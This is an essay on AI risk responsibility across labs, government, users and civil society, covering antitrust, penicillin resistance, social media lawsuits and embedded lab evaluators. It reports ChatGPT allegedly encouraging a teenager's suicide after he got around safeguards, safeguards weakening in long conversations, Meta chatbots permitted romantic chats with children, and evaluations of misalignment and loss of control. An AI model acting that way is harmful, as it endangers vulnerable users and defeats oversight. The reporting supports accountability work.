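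Other decisions in the same period suggest that competition is not the only obstacle. OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent on the day it signed the accord. Altman said the company would delay going public until it could make safety decisions confidently, yet it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went public in November after warning prospective shareholders that its technology might pose existential risks. No rival forced either company to raise money on that timetable, though both would say they need the money to compete.

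If one company cannot slow down for long, all of them could agree to slow down together, but competition law may prevent it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products could look like one, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

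Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards. The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and Ferguson, whose commission enforces competition law, attended their December meeting with officials. He would find it awkward to prosecute them for work the White House had asked them to do. A joint limit on how fast models improve is riskier, because customers would have to wait for a better product. The legal objection is real, but the government can remove it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, and Congress could write an exemption.

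### Can the government leave it to the laboratories?

The administration's best argument is that responsibility should go to whoever understands the danger and can stop it. Developers decide what to train, see the first signs of trouble and can switch off a failing experiment without asking anyone. This fits van de Poel and Sand's conditions for assigning a duty. People who keep building something they describe as possibly fatal also have a weak excuse if they say they are waiting for permission to stop. If the government took over these decisions, a company might be able to blame officials for its own mistakes, and Bessent was right to resist that.

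However, "any time they want to" applies only to a laboratory's own work, and the risk also depends on competitors it cannot halt, including those in China. The administration has also encouraged the race it tells companies they are free to leave. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and attacked Amodei within days of Amodei's proposal to go more slowly.

Officials also acted as if they shared responsibility with the laboratories. Smith praised the administration for informally insisting during 2026 that developers delay products or test them further. If his description is accurate, the government was already deciding which models the public could have, a power the Senate bill would have given it openly, but without a published standard or a clear way for companies to appeal. Informal pressure can work faster than a law, which matters when new models appear every few months, but it depends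 on the interest and goodwill of whoever is in office.

Trump's claim that existing powers are enough has unexpected support from Lina Khan, a frequent critic of large technology companies who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden. She argued in September that the commission could do much more to enforce the law and hold AI companies liable for harm. If she is right, Congress is not the only body responsible for the delay. But officials would still have to use those powers, most of which apply after a company has deceived or injured somebody. The powers do not obviously let an agency examine an untested model before its release.

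### Who else could decide

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, doubts that the companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he grants that Amodei means what he writes but thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that the rules Amodei favours would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already has.

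Karpf's main example is banking, which Amodei had cited as a precedent for evaluators who work inside a company. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government put them there, and they can threaten heavy fines. Karpf expects that independent monitors without that threat would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse. He also predicts that a monitor earning a fifth of an Anthropic engineer's salary would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

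Karpf wrote this twelve days before the White House Accord, and his objection fits the accord better than it fits Amodei's essay. Amodei wanted governments to require evaluators and to have the power to block models, which is hard to reconcile with Karpf's charge that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself. Karpf is more convincing about competitive advantage, since a company that already runs tests loses less than its rivals when tests become compulsory. This gives legislators a reason to write the details themselves, though the rule may still be a good one.

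The September exchange also shows why a government should not decide alone. An official who could block any model without giving reasons could use that power against a company whose chief executive had annoyed the president. The Senate negotiators addressed this by letting companies go to a federal court. OpenAI remains more cautious than Anthropic about letting the government block releases, Giella reports, but it also supports independent testing and mandatory incident reports. Altman wrote in November that "society must answer" how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence, but he proposed no procedure for doing so.

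The parties disagree less about testing than their public quarrel suggests. Cantwell, Klobuchar, Anthropic and Microsoft all want the law to require government experts or independent testers to examine the most capable models. Responding to Smith, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, described a broad consensus for mandatory testing and federal legislation. The harder disputes are over who may stop a release, what evidence they would need, and whether the states must give up their own laws in exchange. Anthropic and Microsoft cannot settle these disputes by publishing more proposals. Congress could settle them by passing a law, but the president has suggested that he would not sign it.

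## Leaving the risk to users: penicillin, social media and chatbots

When neither companies nor governments take charge of a risk, users usually bear it. Producers pass it on through safety advice, warning labels, settings and terms of use. If a label warns of a danger, the producer may later cite it to argue that the buyer knew. A setting protects people who find it and switch it on. Terms of use make the advice part of a contract, so a user who ignores the advice also breaks the contract.

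Most users don't know what they have agreed to. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a social network that did not exist. Reading its terms of service properly would have taken at least 15 minutes, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

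### Why producers like individual remedies

The behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein spent years designing ways to help individuals choose better, but now think this was a mistake. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023) distinguishes remedies that try to change individual behaviour (the i-frame) from remedies that change the rules, prices and institutions around people (the s-frame). A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet is an i-frame remedy, while a tobacco tax or a smoking ban is an s-frame remedy.

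The first argument is that individual remedies achieve little. Two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to things like official letters and forms, ran 126 randomised trials on 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Most of the gap arose because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

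Individual remedies may also weaken support for stronger ones. In one experiment, people who heard about a scheme to nudge households towards green electricity became less supportive of a carbon tax. Their support rose again when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. In Japan, households that researchers asked to list their own energy savings were also less supportive of a carbon tax. The effect is probably modest, since a review of many such studies found that environmentally friendly habits reduced support for policy only slightly.

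Companies have reason to prefer the i-frame because it draws attention away from their own role. Drinks and packaging firms helped found the campaign group Keep America Beautiful in 1953, and its advertisements blamed litter on the people who dropped it. Half a century later, the oil company BP popularised the personal carbon footprint. Chater and Loewenstein compare such companies to a slum landlord who blames his tenants' illnesses on poor hand-washing. The landlord's advice is sound and costs him nothing, but it distracts people from the state of his drains.

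A remedy can work whatever a company's motive for recommending it. Hand-washing, for example, does prevent disease. Chater and Loewenstein also accept that many s-frame policies fail to achieve their aims or backfire.

### The case for relying on users

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, which no central planner can collect. A cook who knows that tonight's guest is allergic to nuts, for example, can choose a precaution that suits the meal better than any rule a chatbot's maker could write without knowing about the guest. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Americans, one participant who had asked AI for recipes said they would not do so for an allergic friend, because "It could be life and death."

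Freedom of choice matters too. People differ in how much risk they will accept for a benefit, and a product safe enough for the most vulnerable user may be useless to everyone else. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's right to take risks with their own lives, but not to harm others. Antibiotics are a hard case for this argument because one person's treatment can make another's infection harder to cure.

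### Fleming and the man with a sore throat

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned about resistance in his December 1945 Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945). He had seen in the laboratory that bacteria could become resistant when exposed to too little of the drug to kill them. He imagined a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. In his example, a Mr X takes some for a sore throat, but not enough, and infects his wife with the now-resistant bacteria. She gets pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies. Fleming held Mr X "primarily responsible" for her death and drew the moral, "If you use penicillin, use enough."

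The warning names a harm, an actor and an action, so it reaches step three of the scale. Fleming foresaw that shops would sell penicillin but did not ask anyone to stop them. Britain's Parliament did so in 1947 by restricting the drug to people with a prescription. Many countries later passed similar laws, but enforcement is often weak. Asa Auta and colleagues (2019) combined studies from 24 countries and found that pharmacies supplied antibiotics without a prescription in 62% of cases. Where doctors are scarce, stricter enforcement would leave some people without drugs they need.

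*The discovery of antibiotics*, a history published by the anti-resistance campaign network ReAct, concludes that Fleming's predictions soon came true. Resistance did arrive quickly, but self-medicating patients like Fleming's Mr X were not the main cause. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that 14% of staphylococcal infections were resistant to penicillin in 1946, 38% in 1947 and 59% in 1948. Patients there received the drug from doctors, and resistant strains spread from one patient to another.

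Patients who take penicillin exactly as instructed can also encourage resistance. A few bacteria may already carry a gene for an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Ernst Chain, who shared Fleming's prize, had described such an enzyme with Edward Abraham in 1940. When penicillin kills the other bacteria, the survivors have more room to multiply, and some can pass the gene to other species.

Fleming's advice may even have done some harm. Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in *The antibiotic course has had its day* (2017) that for most infections there is little evidence that stopping treatment early causes resistance. Taking antibiotics for longer than necessary encourages resistance among the harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin. Tuberculosis is an exception, because incomplete treatment breeds resistant strains. The streptococcus that causes sore throats like Mr X's has still not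 become resistant to penicillin.

Meanwhile, farmers were giving animals small daily doses of antibiotics. They began adding the drugs to feed around 1950 because it made animals grow faster. Patients have almost no influence over how farmers use these drugs, yet Thomas Van Boeckel and colleagues estimated in 2019 that farm animals receive 73% of the antimicrobials sold worldwide.

### What reduced antibiotic use and resistance

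Public advice sometimes works. In 2002 France began a campaign with the slogan "Antibiotics are not automatic", and Elifsu Sabuncu and colleagues (2009) found that winter antibiotic prescriptions fell by 26.5% over five years. The campaign also trained doctors and gave them rapid tests for throat infections, so the fall cannot be attributed to its advertisements alone.

An English trial tested the two approaches separately. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) studied about 1,600 general practices that prescribed more antibiotics than most. England's chief medical officer wrote to doctors at half of them, telling them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in their area. The letter was itself a nudge, but it went to the people who write the prescriptions. Over six months, these practices prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than the others. The researchers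 also sent some practices posters and leaflets for patients, which made no significant difference to prescribing.

Hospitals have gone further through stewardship programmes, in which specialists review prescriptions and doctors often need approval to use the most valuable drugs. David Baur and colleagues (2017) combined 32 studies and found that the programmes cut infections and colonisation with multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria, such as E. coli, by about half. Many of the studies compared the same hospital before and after it introduced a programme, so other improvements may explain part of the drop.

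On farms, rules have produced large changes:

- **Denmark** banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, and its farmers had stopped using all growth promoters by the end of 1999. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues found that the share of one gut bacterium in chickens that could resist avoparcin fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000.
- **The United States** ended the use of medically important antibiotics for growth in 2017 and required a vet's approval for their other uses in feed and water. Sales of these drugs for farm animals fell by a third in a year.
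- **China** banned colistin, a last-resort antibiotic for people, as a growth promoter in 2017. Yang Wang and colleagues (2020) found that resistance to it in *E. coli* from pigs fell from 34% to 5% within about two years. The share of healthy people who carried bacteria with the main resistance gene also fell, from 14% in 2016 to 6% in 2019.

Resistance does not always fall so easily. In Danish pigs, resistance to avoparcin barely changed until farmers also gave up a second drug, tylosin, because the bacteria carried the two resistance genes together. But the farm rules still count as working mitigations by the definition used here, and none of them depended on shoppers or patients to act.

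These successes are small compared with the whole problem. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated in 2024 that resistant bacteria had directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and contributed to 4.71 million. It forecast that direct deaths would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. Deaths among children under five had more than halved since 1990, mostly because fewer children were catching serious infections. Vaccines and clean water contributed much more to that decline than parents measuring doses more carefully.

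### Regretful designers and screen-time tools

In late 2017 several people who had built social media said publicly that they regretted it. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, told Axios that the company's founders had set out to take as much of people's time and attention as possible. "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains," he added. Chamath Palihapitiya, who had led Facebook's growth, told students at Stanford that he felt "tremendous guilt" and that they should take a hard break from social media. He did not let his children use it.

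Justin Rosenstein, an engineer who helped create Facebook's "like" button, told the *Guardian* that he had asked his assistant to set up parental controls on his phone to stop himself from downloading apps. He also supported state regulation of manipulative advertising. But the designers described personal remedies most vividly, and few parents have an assistant or know as much about the product as the people who built it.

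The companies' first response also relied on users. In 2018 Apple, Google and Facebook introduced tools that show people how long they spend on their phones or in an app, and let them set limits. TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day in 2023, but most could enter a passcode and continue. In TikTok's tests, the tool cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that came to light in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky in 2024. TikTok had planned to judge the tool partly by whether news coverage of it improved public trust in the company.

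Limits can work better when people want them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave some of them an app for setting their own daily limits. Over twelve weeks, this group cut their time on social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Paying a different group to cut back reduced use by 39%, and some of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped. The volunteers had joined a study about phone use, so they were probably more eager to change than the average teenager on TikTok.

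A teenager who quits social media alone also loses touch with friends who stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American university students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. They wanted $59 on average if other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. Someone who keeps using an app may therefore prefer a world without it, which they can't bring about by changing the settings on their own phone. This weakens the argument that leaving the matter to users respects what they want.

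### Moving the duty to the platforms

Australia has made social media platforms responsible, requiring them since 10 December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and their parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026, the companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator. Some children had several accounts and others have found ways back, so the figure does not measure how many stopped using social media.

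Juries in the United States have begun to shift responsibility for harm from users to companies. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing platforms that harmed a young woman, known in court as Kaley, who became addicted to them as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because Section 230, a federal law, protects companies from liability for what other people post. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case the day before the Los Angeles verdict.

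The Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused the companies a new trial in June and rejected their argument that Section 230 shielded them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July. The second plaintiff chosen for trial settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*. Thousands of similar cases are waiting. In late September the two sides were still arguing over what evidence the next juries may hear, including alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Jurors who hear about it may blame the family more and the app less.

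The largest change came from a settlement in August 2026, when Meta agreed, days into a trial in Oakland, to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and over $1 billion more to Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a general limit for teenagers of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The judge signed the agreement on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, so Meta cannot quietly drop the limits as it could its own policies.

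*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists other duties. Meta has a year to learn to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults. It must also hide teenagers' "like" counts by default and give an independent auditor access to its data and staff. The auditor can report problems directly to a committee of state attorneys general, but the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, so parents will not be able to judge the results themselves.

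Critics say the agreement still leaves too much to families. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law sues technology companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that it relies on parental controls when companies should design safe products from the start. Jennifer King, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it does not address infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts. According to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the agreement falls short of the protections his state had already won in court.

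Meta wrote that when teenagers meet a restriction on one app, "they simply move to another", which is a good reason to doubt what one company can achieve alone. About $5.3 billion of the money therefore depends on TikTok and YouTube. Ortutay and Chan (2026) explain in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the states receive it only if both companies adopt similar measures, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay the same amount. Meta would then have to tighten its own limits too. The arrangement gives states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals and addresses a problem that no parent could solve by taking away one app. Nobody can yet say whether teenagers are spending less time online as a result.

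### "Check important info"

Developers released chatbots to the public with a warning. OpenAI states near ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes and asks users to check important information, and other developers use similar wording. OpenAI also tells users in its terms not to treat the chatbot's answers as their only source of truth.

The notice is useful when checking is easy. A lawyer who asks for precedents can look each one up, and a journalist can call a person quoted in a chatbot's answer. Checking is much harder when people ask a question because they lack the knowledge to judge the answer. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for coming off the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested the claim. But checking such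 a schedule would have meant asking a doctor, and a person with easy access to one might not have asked a chatbot.

Usage policies deal with a different danger, users who harm others. It is reasonable to hold people responsible for fraud they commit with a chatbot, just as if they had used a telephone. But a policy cannot stop anyone who is willing to break it, so the developer still has to detect misuse and close accounts. When a woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the courts accept this, only the person who broke the rules will be held responsible for the result, which does little to protect the victims.

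### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In its November answer, OpenAI argued that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

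A user who deliberately defeats a safeguard usually bears some responsibility, and no designer can foresee every trick. But the people most affected by a rule against discussing self-harm are the least able to follow it. OpenAI also knew things that Adam and his parents could not have known. On the day the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but no one intervened.

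More than a year after the Raines sued, their case has not reached a jury and the misuse defence remains untested. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that at the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including Raine, to be coordinated. The cases then had to wait for a trial judge. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

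Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. OpenAI may find it awkward to defend that image while arguing that users should not have relied on ChatGPT's answers.

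Changes to the product have probably done more than the terms of use. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which still depend on parents, but the next month it announced changes to the model. It estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. After the update, by its estimate, the model gave unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm about 65% less often. OpenAI chose the test and graded the results itself, and better answers don't necessarily save lives. Still, the improvement reached everyone who used the new model, including people who had never changed their settings.

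### What the public expects of users

Few Americans name users first when asked who should deal with AI's harms. Li and colleagues asked 960 people this question in August 2025 and let them answer in their own words.

| Who should address the potential harms | Share of participants who mentioned them |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
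| The general public | 7.1% |

Participants could name several actors, and 29.5% thought the work should be shared. The figure for users was low, but people answering an open question mention whatever comes to mind, so participants who didn't name users may still have thought users had duties. An earlier American survey that the researchers cite found that people assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to companies. The sample was unusual, as 93% of participants used generative AI and more than half considered themselves proficient.

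Li and colleagues' other results are more informative about what users could do. They described everyday situations, such as cooking for a guest or contesting a parking ticket, and asked some participants what might go wrong. Over a quarter of the answers mentioned invented facts, and a similar share mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Participants rarely mentioned problems that arise before a product reaches them, such as how a company collects its data or what it leaves unsaid about a model's limits. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based". Participants had learned to watch for errors that appear on their screens, which the notice under the text box also warns about.

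### What a user can control

Users can reduce a risk when they can notice it in time, know what to do about it and have the power to do it. The table applies these conditions to some of the risks from antibiotics, social media and chatbots, and to two risks that AI developers have warned about.

| Risk | Can the user notice it? | Can the user reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a legal precedent | Yes, by looking it up | Yes |
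| An adult spends too long on an app | Usually | Partly, with limits they choose |
| A teenager's whole class is on an app | Yes | Hardly, without the others |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | Often not | Yes, by asking a doctor |
| Safeguards weaken during a long conversation | Rarely | Only by stopping |
| Farms breed resistant bacteria | No | Hardly |
| A stranger uses a model to make a weapon | No | No |
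| A developer loses control of its AI | No | No |

For the first two risks, users know something the producer doesn't, so advice or a good setting is a reasonable remedy, though the producer still has to make the setting easy to find and hard to dismiss. Users can also do something about the risks in the middle rows, but their success depends on their age, health and friends, or on facts that only the company has, so leaving those risks to users protects the people who least need protection.

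The last two rows list the risks that worried Hinton, Coxon and Amodei. The experts in the Delphi study rated users among the most exposed to AI's risks, but no notice or setting would help users with these two. People who have never used a chatbot are also exposed, without having agreed to any terms of use.

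## Civil society: unions, campaigners, evaluators and whistleblowers

People who can do little about a risk as individual users can sometimes do more through an organisation. In 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned a trade union about automation. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Wiener had first tried to limit the use of his work by refusing to share it. A researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime report that would help with guided missiles, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his answer in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that such missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he did not expect to publish any further work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the researcher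 could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was a protest and can hardly have delayed the missiles' development.

### Wiener's letter to the auto workers

On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. A company had asked Wiener for advice on automatic control. He had refused, but he expected others to do the work. He predicted that it would lead to "the factory without employees", gave the car assembly line as an example, and expected a critical situation within ten to twenty years. He thought the resulting unemployment would be disastrous under the existing industrial system.

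Wiener asked Reuther to form a policy and suggested two opposite ones. The union could help produce the machines and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the idea. Wiener promised to support either. His letter reaches only step three of the scale because he offered no means of enforcement.

Reuther telegraphed four days later that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet once his negotiations with Ford were over. The record after that is thin, but the two men seem to have met. No joint programme is known to have resulted, and Reuther adopted neither of Wiener's suggestions. He accepted automation and bargained over the proceeds. In 1955 Ford agreed to supplement laid-off workers' state benefits, and Reuther told Congress that year that workers should share in the gains from automation. His union had already won pay rises linked to productivity at General Motors in 1948, so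 the letter probably did not determine his approach. American car factories still employed hundreds of thousands of people twenty years later.

Wiener had nevertheless chosen to warn a group with unusual power. A union can stop production and sign a contract that binds the employer. When Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, they won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and makes studios tell them when material they are given was written by AI. The contract protects only the union's members and their work, and a writers' union has no standing to bargain over the risk that a laboratory loses control of a model.

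### Finding harm and pressing for rules

Most other civil society groups cannot strike, so they have to persuade someone with power. They usually need evidence of harm, and journalists supply much of it. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after the reporter asked about them. Volunteers collect reports like this in the AI Incident Database, which helps researchers see patterns but only includes harms that somebody has noticed and published.

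Governments have done little to fill the gap. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Journalists are least likely to find near misses that happen inside a laboratory, where no customer sees them.

Campaign groups try to turn such evidence into law. Encode, a student-founded group, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and then SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. SB 53 is weaker, but unlike the open letters, it binds frontier developers. The work also made Encode a target of OpenAI, which subpoenaed the group's general counsel for his private communications about the bill while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

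Campaigners can fairly take on a duty to press for rules, but not the duty to prevent the harm, at least by van de Poel and Sand's test, because they have no way to supervise a laboratory or step in. If SB 53 turns out to be too weak, voters can punish the legislators who passed it but not Encode, which is unelected.

### Speaking from inside

Employees know things that reporters and campaigners have to guess at. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Within days Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements. The Vox report had three advantages that Coxon's resignation thread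 in 2026 lacked: the reporter had documents, the practice embarrassed OpenAI in front of its own staff, and OpenAI gave up little by ending it.

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report rule-breaking, but much of what frightens AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It also covers only reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, which excludes public posts on sites such as X.

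In the European Union, general whistleblowing rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect people who go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would give employees in the AI industry similar protection across the United States, even when the danger they report breaks no existing rule.

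### Putting evaluators inside the company

Nonprofit evaluators offer a way to learn what happens inside a laboratory without an employee risking a career. For several years they mainly tested models shortly before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR and Apollo Research among the outside groups that had tested early versions of its o3 model. Such testers could see how a model behaved but could learn little about how the company had trained it or was using it internally.

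The agreements of autumn 2026 went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Five details determine how much such an arrangement can achieve.

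The first is who pays the evaluators. METR is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it extensive free use of their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms, with OpenAI providing computing power, equipment and desks but no payment. Goodfire differs in that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

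Access varies more. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce describes the access it got as "not comparable". Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks with a handful of models and can see the text those models write while working out an answer. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

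Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial. A worried employee therefore cannot use them as a confidential channel. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported concern among Nightingale's researchers that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

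All these evaluators are allowed to publish something. Anthropic gave up its right to veto METR's findings, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was carried out under older terms that still included the veto. Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may well be the company's most capable models, and loss of control could begin with them. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

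Both companies can also remove confidential information. Anthropic can remove only information in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can report what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The evaluators' main protection is the right to tell readers when such limits have affected their conclusions.

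METR soon had to use that right. Its staff could state their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since a report that speeds up the race would defeat its purpose. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR on the central question of whether AI is now accelerating AI research.

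No outsider can order OpenAI or Anthropic to make a change. An assessor who disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions can go to its executives and then to the board's committee, which can delay a release. At Anthropic, METR can publish its objections, but the company can ignore them.

### Bank examiners and auditors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with that of resident bank examiners. Karpf has objected that examiners are backed by law, but the full comparison is less one-sided. The column on examiners describes those who supervise national banks in the United States.

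| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Bank examiners | Auditors of listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors | Not OpenAI, except for computing and workspace | Banks, through compulsory fees | The company they audit |
| What they can see | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see | What OpenAI approves | Any record they ask for | The accounts and supporting records |
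| What the public sees | METR's report, with redactions | Results on released models, with redactions | Very little | The auditor's opinion, in full |
| Who can force a change | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI | The examiners' agency, by legal order | Regulators, and investors if the auditor refuses a clean opinion |

METR can tell the public things that a bank examiner would have to keep secret, but an examiner can enter a bank without its permission, and the examiner's agency can remove the bank's managers. Examiners and auditors both depend on money from the businesses they check. A company that dislikes its auditor can hire another, but a bank must pay its fee even if it dislikes the examiner.

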